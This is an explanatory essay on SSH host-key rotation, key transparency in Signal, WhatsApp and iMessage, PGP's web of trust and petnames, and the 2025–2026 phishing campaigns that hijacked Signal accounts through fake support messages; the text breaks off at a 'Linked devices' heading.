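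Automated systems couldn't read GitHub's announcement of its new host key. Johnson (2023) mentions more than 100 emails about failed jobs from a single build system in *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*. GitHub warned that some of its customers' automated workflows might fail too, and it had to update the component those workflows used.

The old key remained on users' laptops after GitHub replaced it on the server. Until users deleted their old pins, someone with the leaked key could still impersonate GitHub to them without triggering a warning, because the key would match. The users who saw a warning that morning had reached the real GitHub, whose new key didn't match their pins. The warning was still useful because it pushed them to delete a pin that had become dangerous.

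GitHub also had two other host keys, of different types, and clients that used either of them noticed nothing.

### Announcing a new key over a trusted connection

To the client, an unannounced change is "effectively indistinguishable from an on-path adversary hijacking the connection", writes Miller (2026), in *Host key update mechanism for SSH*, a draft internet standard. The remedy is for the server to announce its next key while the client still trusts the present one. OpenSSH calls its version UpdateHostKeys, and it works like this:

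1. The client connects and checks the server's current key against its pin.
2. After the user has logged in, the server sends a list of all its public keys, including any that it has not started to use.
3. The client asks the server to prove that it holds the private half of each key the client hasn't seen before.
4. The server uses each new key to sign a message that contains the key and an identifier for this particular session.
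5. The client verifies the signatures and stores the new keys as further pins for that server. It can also delete pins for keys that the server no longer lists.

After a few weeks or months, the operator retires the old key, and clients that connected in the meantime keep connecting without a warning.

The first design did not require a server to prove that it held the private keys matching the public keys it announced. Miller announced the design on his blog in *Key rotation in OpenSSH 6.8+* (djm, 2015), and two readers found an attack. An intruder who controls an unimportant web server could have it announce the public key of the company's login server as one of its own. The administrator's client would then store that key under the web server's name. The next time a script connects to the web server to change some settings, the intruder forwards the connection to the login server. The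 login server's key matches the pin, so the script changes the settings there instead.

Requiring a proof stopped this but made reserve keys less secure. Miller had suggested that operators generate reserve keys, announce the public halves and lock the private halves in a safe. If someone stole the current key, every client would already have a replacement. But a server can't sign with a key that is in a safe, so the private halves now had to be online, as Miller conceded in a follow-up post. An intruder who takes over the whole server can therefore steal the reserves as well. The reserves still help if only one key leaks, as happened at GitHub.

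OpenSSH's developers turned UpdateHostkeys on by default in 2020. In the discussion, Miller (2020), in *UpdateHostkeys now enabled by default*, responded to the objection that better keys shouldn't be delivered over a connection protected only by an older, weaker key. He wrote that this was "strictly no worse than continuing to use the old key". That seems right for a key that is merely old, but it is less clear for a stolen one. A thief who intercepts the connection can announce a key of their own, and the client will store it. If the user later learns of the theft and removes only the stolen key, the client will still trust the key the thief added.

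The lack of such a mechanism has also caused problems. Miller (2020), in *Future deprecation of ssh-rsa*, blames it for keeping servers on weak algorithms and short keys for longer than they should have been, and for preventing them from adopting better ones. Operators had to choose between keeping a weak key and showing all their users a frightening message.

UpdateHostKeys can't repair a bad first contact, because an interceptor whose key the client has pinned can announce keys too. It doesn't reach clients that don't connect during the changeover. It also does nothing on connections where the user has turned off host key checking and the client has no trusted key to start from, so it does little for the scripts that most need smooth key changes.

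### Old devices and advance commitments

Keybase, a messaging and file-sharing service that Zoom bought in 2020, applied the same idea to people. Each of a user's devices has its own key. When Bob buys a new phone, he confirms it on his laptop, and the laptop signs a statement that the phone's key is also his. Ana's app already knows the laptop's key, so it can verify the statement and accept the phone without troubling her. Each statement includes a hash of the one before, which means that the service can't quietly remove one from the middle. (It could hold back the newest ones, a problem that key transparency addresses.)

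Signatures can greatly increase the share of warnings that are real. If they explain 99% of innocent changes, the million contacts in the earlier example produce 2,000 unexplained changes a year instead of 200,000. With ten attacks among them, about 1 warning in 200 is real, and a user with 50 contacts sees a warning once every ten years on average. People might take warnings this rare seriously. But attackers could switch to getting their own keys signed, since anyone who gets hold of Bob's unlocked laptop can use it to approve their own phone.

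Bob can protect against theft of his current key by committing to the next one in advance. He creates his next key pair, K2, along with the current one, K1, and keeps the private half of K2 offline. He gives Ana the public half of K1 and H(K2), a hash of the next public key, and her program stores both. To change keys, Bob reveals the public half of K2 and uses the private half to sign a statement that names him and includes H(K3) for the following change. Ana's program hashes the public key he revealed and compares the result with the stored hash.

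Someone who steals K1 can impersonate Bob for as long as Ana's program accepts K1. They can't move her pin to a key of their own, because they would need a key that hashes to H(K2). When Bob switches to K2, the thief is locked out. K2 only has to sign when it comes into use, so Bob can leave it in the safe until then, which solves the problem Miller ran into with reserve keys. The weakness is that Bob has to look after a key he may not need for years.

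### When the old key is lost

If Bob lost his only phone in the lake and has no committed key stored elsewhere, he can't sign anything that links his new key to the old pinned one. Ana's program therefore can't distinguish his new key from an impostor's. A second device, a printed backup key or a copy of the old key would have prevented this. According to Signal's help page, moving to a new phone doesn't always change the safety number.

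Otherwise, Bob has to prove his identity by some means other than the key, and an impostor could use the same means. If a text message to his phone number is enough to restore his account, the account is only as safe as the phone number. The warning to his contacts is then the main protection left, which is a reason to keep it even though it is usually a false alarm.

A service can make recovery harder to abuse by involving several people. Suppose Bob names five friends, any three of whom can approve a new key. If an impostor has a 5% chance of fooling each one, independently, the chance of fooling at least three is about 0.12%. If each friend is reachable 90% of the time, Bob can get his account back about 99% of the time. The same story may fool all five friends, so the real risk is probably higher than 0.12%. The service can also notify Bob's existing devices and wait several days before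 accepting the new key. If Bob still has his old key, he can cancel the request during that time, but if he has lost it, he has to wait to get his account back.

Ana's task is simpler. She should treat the new key as another first contact, with the added risk that someone is exploiting a name she already knows, and check it over an independent channel before relying on anything she established with the old key. Her program should also keep a record of the old pin so that it can recognize the old key if it reappears. If that happens after "Bob" has reported the key lost, either the person using the old key or the person using the new one is an impostor.

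### Why browsers gave up key pinning

HTTP Public Key Pinning, a web standard from 2015, had almost no provision for recovery. On a visitor's first visit, a website could send the browser a list of key hashes to store and a period of validity. Until that period ended, the browser refused any connection to the site unless the certificates included one of the listed keys, and the visitor could not click past the error.

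The standard required each site to commit in advance to at least one backup key. But an operator who lost both keys, or listed the wrong ones, shut out every returning visitor, possibly for months. The operator couldn't send a corrected list, because browsers would refuse the connection that carried it. An attacker who controlled a site for an hour could cause the same lockout by making browsers pin a key that only the attacker held, then demand a ransom for the key after leaving.

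Few sites took the risk. In 2017 Google's Chrome developers proposed dropping the feature, citing low use, the difficulty of choosing keys that would keep working, and the danger that attackers would set pins of their own. Chrome removed it in early 2019 and Firefox a year later. Websites already had certificate authorities to vouch for their keys, and public logs had made false certificates easier to discover, so pinning added only modest protection while risking disaster. SSH users mostly have no authority to fall back on. They can also delete a bad pin themselves, which makes SSH's pins much more practical, though easier to defeat.

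### When the algorithm fails

Signed key changes depend on the owner being the only one who can sign with the old key. In a joint statement published in December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, eight large technology companies had backed a faster move across the internet in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The US National Security Agency also called for a faster move. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant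 encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that the episode has made the ability to switch algorithms the real measure of readiness.

The two laboratories did not name the affected algorithms, so the consequences for SSH or messaging keys can only be inferred. It is fairly safe to infer that a new signature algorithm will need a new key, and that every pin for the old key will produce a warning unless the new key is first introduced using the old one. If all million contacts in the example changed keys within a year and the attack rate stayed the same, only 1 warning in 100,000 would signal an attack. Users would have a good excuse for dismissing all of them, as GitHub's users had for one morning, and an attacker could plan for that.

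The second inference is that a signature by the old key is worthless as evidence, however carefully the client checks it, if attackers can work out the private key from its public half or forge signatures without it. Such attackers match the pin, so they cause no warning, and they can also sign an announcement that moves the pin to a key of their own.

A client that stores a server's post-quantum key while the old algorithm is still sound can therefore keep trusting that key after the old algorithm is broken. Miller expects UpdateHostKeys to help with this change. A hash that a client stored in time also remains good, provided that the committed key uses a sound algorithm and the hash function remains secure. Clients that connect only after attackers can forge the old signatures have neither, so their users will have to compare fingerprints over an independent channel, as they were supposed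 to do at first contact.

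## Can a third party make the introduction?

Ana doesn't have to accept an unknown key blindly if someone she already relies on can tell her which key to expect. An introducer is a third party that vouches for the link between a name and a key. Ana's software still needs a true copy of the introducer's own key, so the problem of first contact remains. But one introducer can cover thousands of counterparties, and its key can come with the software she installs.

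### Fingerprints in the domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) turns a server's name into a numerical address. Since 2006, a standard has let the owner of a name also publish the fingerprints of its SSH server's keys in DNS entries called SSHFP records. When Ana's client meets an unknown server, it can fetch the record, compute the fingerprint of the key it received, and compare the two.

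An interceptor on the café's network can forge ordinary DNS answers as easily as SSH keys. The standard therefore lets clients rely on a record only if they can authenticate it, in practice with DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for DNS. Usually a separate machine, the resolver, checks the signatures and reports the result with a flag in its reply. Neef and Wisiol point out that this assumes a trustworthy network between the client and the resolver. The interceptor controls that network in the café, so Ana's laptop would have to check the signatures itself or reach the resolver over an authenticated connection.

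A domain owner who publishes a false fingerprint can mislead people only about the owner's own server. The greater danger is an outsider who breaks into the owner's DNS account and publishes the fingerprint of a different key. The client's check then passes for that key. DNS keeps no public history of its answers, so the owner may never learn of the change if the intruder later restores the old record.

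Few servers offer this check. Neef and Wisiol took a list of a million popular domains and got usable answers for 953,147. Only 105 had fingerprint records. The researchers reached SSH servers at 72 of those, and at 63 at least one published fingerprint matched. DNSSEC protected the records of 28. The other 35 had published correct fingerprints, but an interceptor could replace them. A larger sample of 136.5 million names contained 3,896 with matching, protected records. In both samples, roughly 1 name in 35,000 had such records.

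These figures somewhat understate the use of the records. Many popular domains have no SSH server for outsiders, and a public scan can't reach companies' internal networks, as APNIC's *Improving SSH’s security with SSHFP DNS records* (2022) notes. But OpenSSH has supported the check for nearly 20 years and still leaves it off by default, so even a correct record helps only users who have turned the check on.

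### Host certificates

An organisation can also vouch for its own servers. It creates a certificate authority, which here is another key pair, and uses the private key to sign a host certificate for each server. The certificate lists the server's name, its public key and an expiry date. The server sends it when Ana connects. Her client checks the signature with the authority's public key, which someone has already installed on her laptop, and connects without a prompt.

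With a certificate authority, a reinstalled server only needs a new certificate, which suits an organisation that reinstalls 2,000 servers a day. But APNIC notes that to set this up, someone has to put the authority's key on every user's device and sign every host key, which may not be feasible everywhere.

Certificates also concentrate the risk in one key. If Ana accepts 50 servers' keys on first use, each with a 0.1% chance of interception, the expected number of servers with a false key is 0.05. If she accepts one authority's key on first use with the same 0.1% chance, a false key puts all 50 servers at risk, so the expected number of servers at risk is still 0.05. She gains only because she can check one key carefully, which few people would do 50 times.

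A dishonest authority, or a thief with its private key, can sign a false key for any server name that Ana's client lets it vouch for. The client will then connect without warning Ana. SSH has no public certificate log where the server's real owner could find the false certificate.

### Observers in several places

Perspectives, a 2008 system from Carnegie Mellon University, needs no cooperation from the server's owner. *Perspectives*, by Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, assumes that an attacker usually controls one part of the network, such as a café's router, or controls more of it only briefly. It proposes a group of at least five observers, called notaries, in different parts of the internet. Each notary regularly connects to servers as an ordinary client would and records the keys they present. It then signs a statement that it saw a given server use a given key between two dates. The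 statement does not establish who owns the server.

Ana's client consults the notaries when it has no pin for a server or when the key conflicts with its pin. It accepts the key if at least q of the n notaries it asks see the same key now and have seen it continuously for some minimum time. Suppose it asks ten notaries and requires eight of them to have seen the key for three days. An interceptor in the café can't get a false key accepted, because all ten notaries see the server's real key. The interceptor can't forge their signed replies, and blocking the replies would still leave the false key without the eight confirmations it needs.

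An attacker who controls the server's own connection can show the false key to all ten notaries as well as to Ana. The three-day minimum is then her only protection, and it stops working once the attack has lasted three days.

The notaries may be dishonest. An attacker would need to control eight of the ten, as well as Ana's connection, to get her client to accept a false key. Three dishonest notaries could stop it from accepting any new key, because the other seven can't make eight. Raising q therefore makes it harder to get a false key accepted but easier to block new keys. The design has other notaries keep copies of each notary's past observations, to stop it from inventing a long history for a new key. The researchers didn't build this part, partly because they ran all the notaries themselves. Users of the public release therefore had to trust one operator.

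Notaries are also useful when a known key changes. If most of them still see the old key, someone is probably intercepting Ana's connection. If all of them see the new one, the server has probably changed its key. On the morning GitHub replaced its key, notaries would have agreed on the new one once they had all probed the site again. But a client that required notaries to have seen a key for three days would have refused to connect to the real GitHub until 27 March.

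OpenSSH never adopted the system. An AI agent that can use machines on several networks could do this on a small scale by fetching an unfamiliar server's key from each machine and comparing the results. This would expose an interceptor near the agent, but it doesn't work for servers that only one network can reach.

### How Signal checks its own directory

Signal's server already makes introductions, because it tells Ana's phone which key belongs to Bob. Until recently, Ana could detect a false answer only by comparing safety numbers. On 11 August 2026 Signal announced automatic key verification, which uses key transparency: the server keeps a record of everyone's keys that it can add to but not secretly rewrite, and Bob's phone searches the record for keys that aren't his. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, describes the parts:

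1. **The log of changes.** Signal adds an entry whenever someone registers, re-creates an account, or changes a phone number or username. The entry links the number or username to a public key, in a scrambled form that hides both from outsiders.
2. **The searchable index.** Reading a billion entries would take too long, so each new entry comes with a new edition of an index that covers the log up to that point.
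3. **Ana's lookup of Bob.** Suppose the log has 100 entries and Bob's only entry is number 37. The index as of entry 50 contains Bob, so his entry is number 50 or earlier. The index as of entry 25 does not, so it lies between 26 and 50. Halving the range in this way finds entry 37 in seven steps, and a log of a billion entries takes about 30.
4. **Bob's self-check.** Bob's phone regularly searches for his own number by the same route, so it inspects the entries that Ana's phone would find. It knows his real key and can recognise a false one.
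5. **The auditors' signatures.** Outside auditors check that each new version of the log and index only adds to the last one, and sign it.

The server searches the records, but the phones can verify the results because the records form a Merkle tree. The server hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, called the tree head. Any change to an entry changes the head. To prove that Bob's entry is in the tree, the server sends the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level, and Ana's phone recomputes the head. A tree with 2^32 entries, about four billion, has 32 levels, so the proof needs 32 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1 KB.

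This would not stop a malicious server from keeping two trees, one that shows Bob his real key and another that shows Ana a false key for Bob, because each phone's calculation would still come out right. The auditors are there to prevent this. Trail of Bits (a security firm), Cloudflare and Signal each run one. (The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* counts only the two outside firms.) Each auditor commits to signing a single continuous history, and phones require all three signatures, so one honest auditor is enough to expose a second tree.

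The auditors can't judge whether an entry is true. If the server adds a false key for Bob to the log in the proper way, all three will sign it, and only Bob's phone can detect it. The server could also add a false key and restore the real one a few days later. The log keeps both changes, so Yen advises people to look up their contacts again from time to time. Ana would then see that Bob's key differs from the one she received earlier and, as with any changed key, would have to ask him about it through another channel.

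### Why different records can last a week

According to Trail of Bits, a phone accepts a tree head without a fresh signature for that version of the log if, within the past seven days, every auditor has endorsed the history it belongs to.

Suppose the auditors all sign the log at noon on 1 June. A minute later, a malicious server gives Ana's phone a continuation in which Bob has a false key, and gives everyone else the true one. Both versions extend the log from noon, so Ana's phone accepts the one it receives. The auditors keep signing the true version and never sign Ana's, because that would mean endorsing two histories. At noon on 8 June, the last signature that covers any part of her version becomes seven days old. Her phone then displays a warning, and automatic verification fails.

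The limit is presumably seven days because, with a limit of an hour, any auditor's outage would soon turn verification off for everyone. An attacker could still read a great deal in a week, though without the auditors Ana might never find out.

The warning is weak. If Bob's phone can't verify the log or finds an unexpected key, it shows the feature as "currently unavailable for your device". According to Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?*, a wrong clock setting or an outdated phone number can also make the check unavailable, and a missing status does not mean that someone has compromised the chat. Most people who see the message will have a harmless fault, so they'll have as good a reason to ignore it as they have to ignore key-change warnings.

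### What the green checkmark leaves open

Bob's self-check runs automatically, but to check Bob's key, Ana has to open the safety number screen and tap a button. If she never does, her phone apparently doesn't compare his key with the log. A malicious server could then send her a key for Bob that isn't in the log, and Bob's self-check would still pass. The new feature means people don't have to compare sixty digits, which they do badly, but they still have to open a screen that most of them never visit.

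Deterrence is the main protection for users who don't check. Lookups don't identify the account that makes them, so someone who controls the server can't easily tell who will check. As in the WhatsApp dispute, deterrence works better against mass interception than against an attack on one person.

The check also requires Bob's phone number. If he and Ana met through usernames and haven't exchanged numbers, or if he has changed his number since, they have to compare safety numbers instead. The log records only which key belongs to an account, so the check can't detect that someone has taken over the account.

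Signal also writes the app that does the checking. Anyone can inspect the code, but a malicious update could remove the checks. The system therefore protects users much better against a compromised server than against dishonesty by Signal itself.

### WhatsApp and Apple

WhatsApp introduced key transparency before Signal did. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, illustrates the need for it with a group of 100 people. Each of the group's 4,950 pairs of members has its own security code, and members would have to compare codes again whenever someone joined or changed phones. WhatsApp handles tens of thousands of key changes a minute, so it adds them to its log in batches.

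iMessage requires less effort from the user. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a system that checks contacts automatically if both people have turned it on.

| | Signal | WhatsApp | iMessage |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the check of a contact starts | The user taps a button | The user opens the security code page | Automatically, if both users have opted in |
| Who checks that the log is consistent | Three auditors, whose signatures the app requires | Anyone who wants to, from published proofs | Users' own devices, plus an internal Apple auditor at launch |

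Cloudflare has been one of the verifiers of WhatsApp's proofs since September 2024, so one company now audits the two largest encrypted messaging services. The Next Web sees this as a concentration of power but thinks Trail of Bits' role at Signal answers the objection.

Apple's devices check for a second version of the log by comparing hashes of it, which they put in the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages. An attacker who sits between Ana and Bob can alter the hashes in that conversation, but not the ones Ana exchanges with other friends. If 1 message in 100 carried a hash (an assumed rate), 200 messages to those friends would have an 87% chance of including at least one hash.

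Apple also reduced the number of warnings caused by harmless key changes. Each account has a signing key that only the user's devices hold. A new phone receives this key through the user's encrypted iCloud Keychain and signs its own messaging keys with it, so changing phones doesn't trigger a warning. People with a public role can publish a code derived from the account key. A stranger who saves that code in a contact card can check the key from the first message, provided the code came from a genuine page.

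### Detecting false keys without auditors

Yadav, Gosain and colleagues (2022) saw no evidence that outside organisations would be willing to audit messaging services, so in *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* they designed three systems in which users' phones do the auditing. Signal has since found two willing organisations, one of which, Trail of Bits, works without pay, but a smaller service may not be able to find any.

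In the simplest design, phones send their contacts the signed tree head they received from the server. Two different heads signed by the server for the same period prove that it has kept two versions, and anyone can verify this proof. However, a server that intercepts all of Bob's conversations can defeat this check by replacing the heads he sends and receives.

Another design relies on anonymity. Ana and Bob each request Bob's key at regular intervals, through a network such as Tor that hides who is asking. To avoid discovery, the server has to send the false key to Ana and the real one to Bob, but it can't tell their requests apart. It guesses correctly half the time, so it survives m rounds with probability

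(1/2)^m,

or about 1 in 1,000 after ten rounds. If the server has given the false key to c of Bob's contacts, the probability falls to (1/(c + 1))^m. This method doesn't produce proof, though. Bob can accuse the server's operator, the operator can accuse Bob of lying, and nobody else can tell who is right.

Yadav and colleagues recommend combining the two ideas. Each phone fetches the tree head twice, once openly and once anonymously. To keep deceiving Ana, the server would have to pick out her anonymous request from those of all its users. If it fails, she has two contradictory heads, both signed by the server. With daily rounds, detection takes about a day, and the checks use around 1 MB of data a month.

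In one attack, the server puts a false key for Bob in the one log that everybody sees, and the attacker impersonates him to all his contacts. Bob's phone detects the false key at its next check, but it can't alert his contacts because their messages now go to the attacker, so Bob has to reach them some other way. The researchers leave open how an app should tell people about an attack and what it should advise them to do.

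A common protocol would make it easier for other services to build such logs. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), which was still a draft in November, specifies one for the internet's standards body. Signal based its system on an earlier draft. The same method could work for registries of AI agents if each agent or its owner checked the agent's entry the way Bob's phone checks his.

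### Introductions by people

Users of PGP, an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, vouched for one another's keys in a "web of trust". If Carol has met Bob, looked at his passport and compared his key's fingerprint, she can sign the key to assert that it belongs to the person named on it. If Ana has Carol's key, she can verify the signature, but she then has to decide whether Carol is likely to have checked properly.

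GnuPG, a free program that works with PGP keys, turns that decision into a rule. Ana rates how carefully each of her acquaintances checks keys. By default, the program accepts a key if one person she trusts fully or three people she trusts marginally have signed it, and the chain of signatures back to her has at most five steps. Reliability falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If each step is right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. Requiring three signatures helps if the signers checked independently, but one good forged passport could fool all three.

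If Carol knowingly signs a false key, Ana's program will accept it. Ana may find out when she meets the real Bob, and Carol's signature is then evidence against her. An attacker can also invent signers. In 2014 researchers copied the best-connected part of the web of trust, using false keys that had signed one another just as the real ones had. No chain of signatures linked those keys to a real user, so GnuPG's rule would have rejected them, but they could still mislead a person who judged a key by its number of signatures.

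The public servers that stored PGP keys accepted additions from anyone and deleted nothing. In 2019 someone attached tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two well-known developers, and some programs could no longer handle those keys. GnuPG then began to ignore other people's signatures on keys from such servers by default, which removed the easiest way to find a chain of signatures. A record that nobody can erase needs some control over who can add to it. Signal has that control because it makes the entries itself.

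Newer apps keep introductions private and short. In Briar, a messenger that works without a central server, Carol can introduce two of her contacts to each other. If both agree, their apps exchange keys through Carol. She could substitute her own keys and read their messages to each other, so Briar marks the new contact as unverified, unlike one whose QR code the user scanned in person.

Delta Chat, which sends encrypted messages over email servers, introduces contacts when someone adds a member to a group. It has shown the introducer's name in the new contact's profile, and users can follow the names back to a person whose code they scanned themselves. If Ana later discovers that a key was false, she can see who introduced it and check that person's other introductions. She can also ask a friend who met Bob separately for a second introduction. If the two keys match, an attacker would have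 had to deceive or recruit both friends to pass off a false one.

### Names that only the user assigns

An introduction gives Ana a key, but she will recognise Bob by the name on her screen. In most apps Bob chooses that name, and an impostor can choose the same one. A petname is a private name that Ana assigns to a key. Her program displays it only for messages from that key and keeps it apart from whatever name the sender claims.

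Suppose Ana saves her landlord's key under the petname "Landlord, Elm Street". If a stranger opens an account under the landlord's real name, the program shows an unknown key whose owner uses that name. It doesn't show the petname, because the stranger's key isn't the one Ana saved. An ordinary pin check misses this look-alike, but petnames expose it because the program shows each petname only for the key pinned to it.

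If everyone is to use the same memorable names, someone has to decide who gets which, and that authority can make mistakes or take bribes. Ana's petnames need no such authority because they mean something only to her. But they don't show whether she put the right name on a key in the first place. She also loses much of the benefit if the program suggests the sender's own choice of name and she accepts it without thinking.

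When an introducer supplies the name, the program can show where it came from. Ana learns more from "Carol's plumber" than from "Bob", and she can replace the introducer's name with her own petname once she has dealt with him. An AI agent could likewise store "the key my owner calls the landlord" separately from "a key whose holder claims to be the landlord", and refuse to treat the second as the first.

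### Vouching for a key and vouching for conduct

When Carol signs Bob's key, she vouches that it belongs to him, not that he pays his debts. She can confirm that the key is his in one meeting, and this remains true until he changes or loses the key. Whether he'll behave well is a prediction. It depends on the task, since a good plumber may be a bad borrower, and it can become wrong even if his key stays the same. Carol may also have a reason to flatter him, such as a commission or a friendship.

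The two kinds of vouching also differ in how well they pass along a chain. If Carol correctly confirms Dave's key and Dave correctly confirms Bob's, Ana has the right key for Bob. But if Carol finds Dave honest and Dave finds Bob honest, Ana knows little about Bob, because Carol may never have seen how well Dave judges people. Even with a chain of keys, Ana must judge one narrow aspect of conduct, whether each signer checks carefully before signing. GnuPG keeps her ratings of this private and separate from her signatures, so she can sign a careless friend's key without recommending him as an introducer.

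Software can blur the distinction with a single mark. Signal shows a green checkmark with the words "Encryption verified", but warns that the person using the account can still be pretending to be someone else, or a company. A swindler who registers a new number has a correct entry in the log. If Ana's agent treated the checkmark as permission to pay an invoice, it would pay the swindler. Before paying, the agent would need evidence about the debt and about who is owed the money, which a directory of keys doesn't contain.

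## How do impostors succeed without triggering a key warning?

A pin protects the link between an account and its key. An impostor can avoid breaking that link by opening a new account, for which nobody has a pin, or by gaining control of the real one. These methods mostly require a convincing message, while substituting a key requires a position on the network or control of a server.

### A changed key and a new sender

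*Johnny 2* (Garfinkel and Miller, 2005), an early email experiment, compared how people respond to a changed key and to an unfamiliar address. Its 43 participants, who had no experience of secure email, each played a worker on a US political campaign. The software stored each fictional colleague's key at first contact. An attacker then posed as colleagues and asked for the campaign's secret schedule in three kinds of message: one signed with a changed key, one from an address the participant had never seen, and one with no signature.

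One group used an ordinary email program. The other two saw a coloured border around each message: green if the key matched the stored one, yellow if the key was new, red if it had changed, and grey if the message was unsigned but the sender normally signed. One of these two also got a short explanation of the colours. The table shows the share of participants who sent the attacker the schedule.

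| Group | Changed key | New address | No signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email program | 71% | 79% | 75% |
| Coloured borders | 64% | 50% | 58% |
| Coloured borders and explanation | 13% | 60% | 43% |

Once participants knew what red meant, the changed key fooled only two of 15, but the new address still fooled nine. With groups this small, the differences between the three groups in the new-address column could easily be due to chance. A yellow border was weak evidence of an attack, because every honest colleague's first message also had one. Some participants clicked "Encrypt" before sending the schedule, hoping to protect it, but they were encrypting it for the attacker.

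### Fake support accounts

Anyone with a phone number can open a Signal account and call it "Signal Support". CyberHUB-AM's *Technical Writeup* (2025) described a campaign that did this in September 2025, and a much larger one became public in Germany the following January. The attack works like this:

1. The attackers write to the target as Signal Support and report suspicious activity on the account.
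2. They start to register the target's phone number on a device of their own. Signal responds by sending a genuine verification code to the target by SMS.
3. They ask the target to type the code into the chat, and often the Signal PIN as well.
4. They use these to complete the registration, and the target's own phone loses access to the account.

The SMS does come from Signal, which probably makes the support account more believable. One of the sample messages in FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) asks for the code and then adds, "Don't tell anyone the code. Not even Signal employees."

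According to the two US agencies, the campaign gave the attackers access to thousands of accounts worldwide. Reuter (2026) reports in *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* that Amnesty International's security researchers found more than 13,700 phone numbers of potential victims in the attackers' database in January. German media reported that two federal ministers and the president of the Bundestag fell for the attack, and Bernhard (2026), in *Signal Phishing Attack*, names a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service as another victim. The US and Dutch governments blame Russian state hackers.

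eWeek's *Russian-Linked Phishing Campaign Targets Signal, WhatsApp Users* quotes a statement from Signal that the attacks had not compromised its encryption or infrastructure. This is also the conclusion of the government advisories. The attackers did not need to break either, because the targets gave them what Signal requires to register a phone.

Attackers can also use each captured account to capture others. Reuter reports that they extract the victim's contacts and then write to them. To use assumed figures, if an account yields 200 people the attackers haven't tried before and 1% of them give up their codes, each capture leads to two more. The campaign can keep growing as long as each capture leads to more than one other on average, so even a very low success rate may be enough.

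### What the victim's contacts see

A takeover of this kind changes the key, so the victim's contacts can get a notice that their safety number has changed. *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026), a warning from Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV) and its cybersecurity office (BSI), lists this notice as a sign that a contact may have lost their account and advises people to ask the contact about it through another channel.

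Pinning detects the key change here, but people who are used to ignoring the notice when a friend buys a new phone will probably ignore this one too. The attackers may also move the account to their own phone number, which can produce a separate notice that the contact has changed numbers.

The victim may not notice much either. CyberInsider's *Signal and WhatsApp accounts of govt officials targeted by Russian hackers* explains that Signal keeps old conversations on the phone, so they can reappear when the victim registers again. Registering again creates a new account, however, and the attackers still have the old one. The fake support account sometimes tells the victim to register again, presumably to keep them from raising the alarm.

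The two accounts can then appear side by side in a group chat under the same name. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026) advises members to look for such duplicates and check them by email or telephone. If the person doesn't have two accounts, the group's administrator should remove both and let the real owner ask to rejoin. Removing both is sensible because the member list doesn't show which account is the impostor's, and the older, more familiar one may well be the stolen one.

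Attackers have also renamed stolen accounts "Deleted account" to avoid attention. Signal notifies the group when a member changes their display name, but sends no such notice when someone really deletes their account. A notice that a member is now called "Deleted account" is therefore a sign of an attack, although only someone who knows this difference would recognise it.

*Phishing via Messenger-Dienste insbesondere Signal* (2026), a German guide for people affected by the campaign, warns that attackers who have seen a group's invitation link can use it to rejoin with a new account after the stolen one is removed. It advises administrators to replace or switch off these links. The guide also says that victims who have completely lost an account can't get it back and that Signal can't delete it for them, so they have to reach their contacts some other way and ask them to block it.

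### What a Signal PIN protects

An attacker can obtain an SMS code without asking the target for it, for example by persuading a phone company to move the target's number to another SIM card. Signal's PIN is partly a defence against this. *I have no idea what they're trying to accomplish* (Bailey, Markert and Aviv, 2021) describes the PIN's two uses. The PIN protects an encrypted copy of the user's contacts, profile, settings and group memberships on Signal's servers, which the user can restore to a new phone. If the user also turns on an option called registration lock, nobody can register their number on another device without the PIN.

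The lock expires once the user's app has gone seven days without contacting Signal's server, so that people who forget their PIN can eventually register again. The app makes contact regularly even if the user rarely opens it, so an attacker can't get around the lock just by waiting for a week when the user sends no messages.

In the September 2025 campaign, the attackers asked for the SMS code, and CyberHUB-AM noted that this worked only if the target had left registration lock off. The 2026 messages also asked for the PIN, which gets past the lock. The PIN also protects a stored copy of account data that includes contacts but no messages. This fits the German authorities' finding that attackers who had taken over an account could see the victim's contacts but no earlier messages.

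The attackers later went after the messages too. A June update from the FBI and CISA, *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), describes fake support accounts that tell people to turn on Signal's message backups and paste the recovery key into the chat. With that key, the attackers can read old conversations. The key stays valid if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, so the attackers may be able to take over that account as well. The victim has to generate a new key to prevent this, but the attackers will still have any backup they've already downloaded.

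People are easier to trick into revealing a secret if they don't know what it is for. Bailey and colleagues asked 235 Signal users to explain in their own words how Signal uses the PIN. The researchers judged that 132 (56%) could do so. Of the other 103, 57 gave no real answer, 21 thought the PIN protected their messages, and another 21 thought it locked the app on their phone.

That last mistake matters most here. If Ana believes the PIN only stops people who pick up her phone from opening the app, she may see little harm in giving it to a stranger who has never touched the phone. Of the 132 who could explain the PIN, only 23 mentioned registration. Those 23 are about 10% of the whole sample, though others may have known about the registration lock without mentioning it.

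The true level of understanding is probably lower, because many of the participants came from Signal's own forum and from Reddit, and 64% had a technical background. The survey also came before these campaigns and did not test whether anyone would give away their PIN.

Of the 235 participants, 86% had set a PIN, some because they thought Signal required it. Signal also asks users to re-enter their PIN from time to time so that they don't forget it, at intervals that grow from 12 hours to two weeks. This seems to work, since 89% of those who still used a PIN said they rarely or never had trouble remembering it. But the reminders also get people used to typing in their PIN whenever something that looks like Signal asks for it. According to BfV and BSI, users can recognize a genuine prompt because it hides the PIN behind dots or asterisks, whereas a chat displays it in plain text.

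### Linked devices

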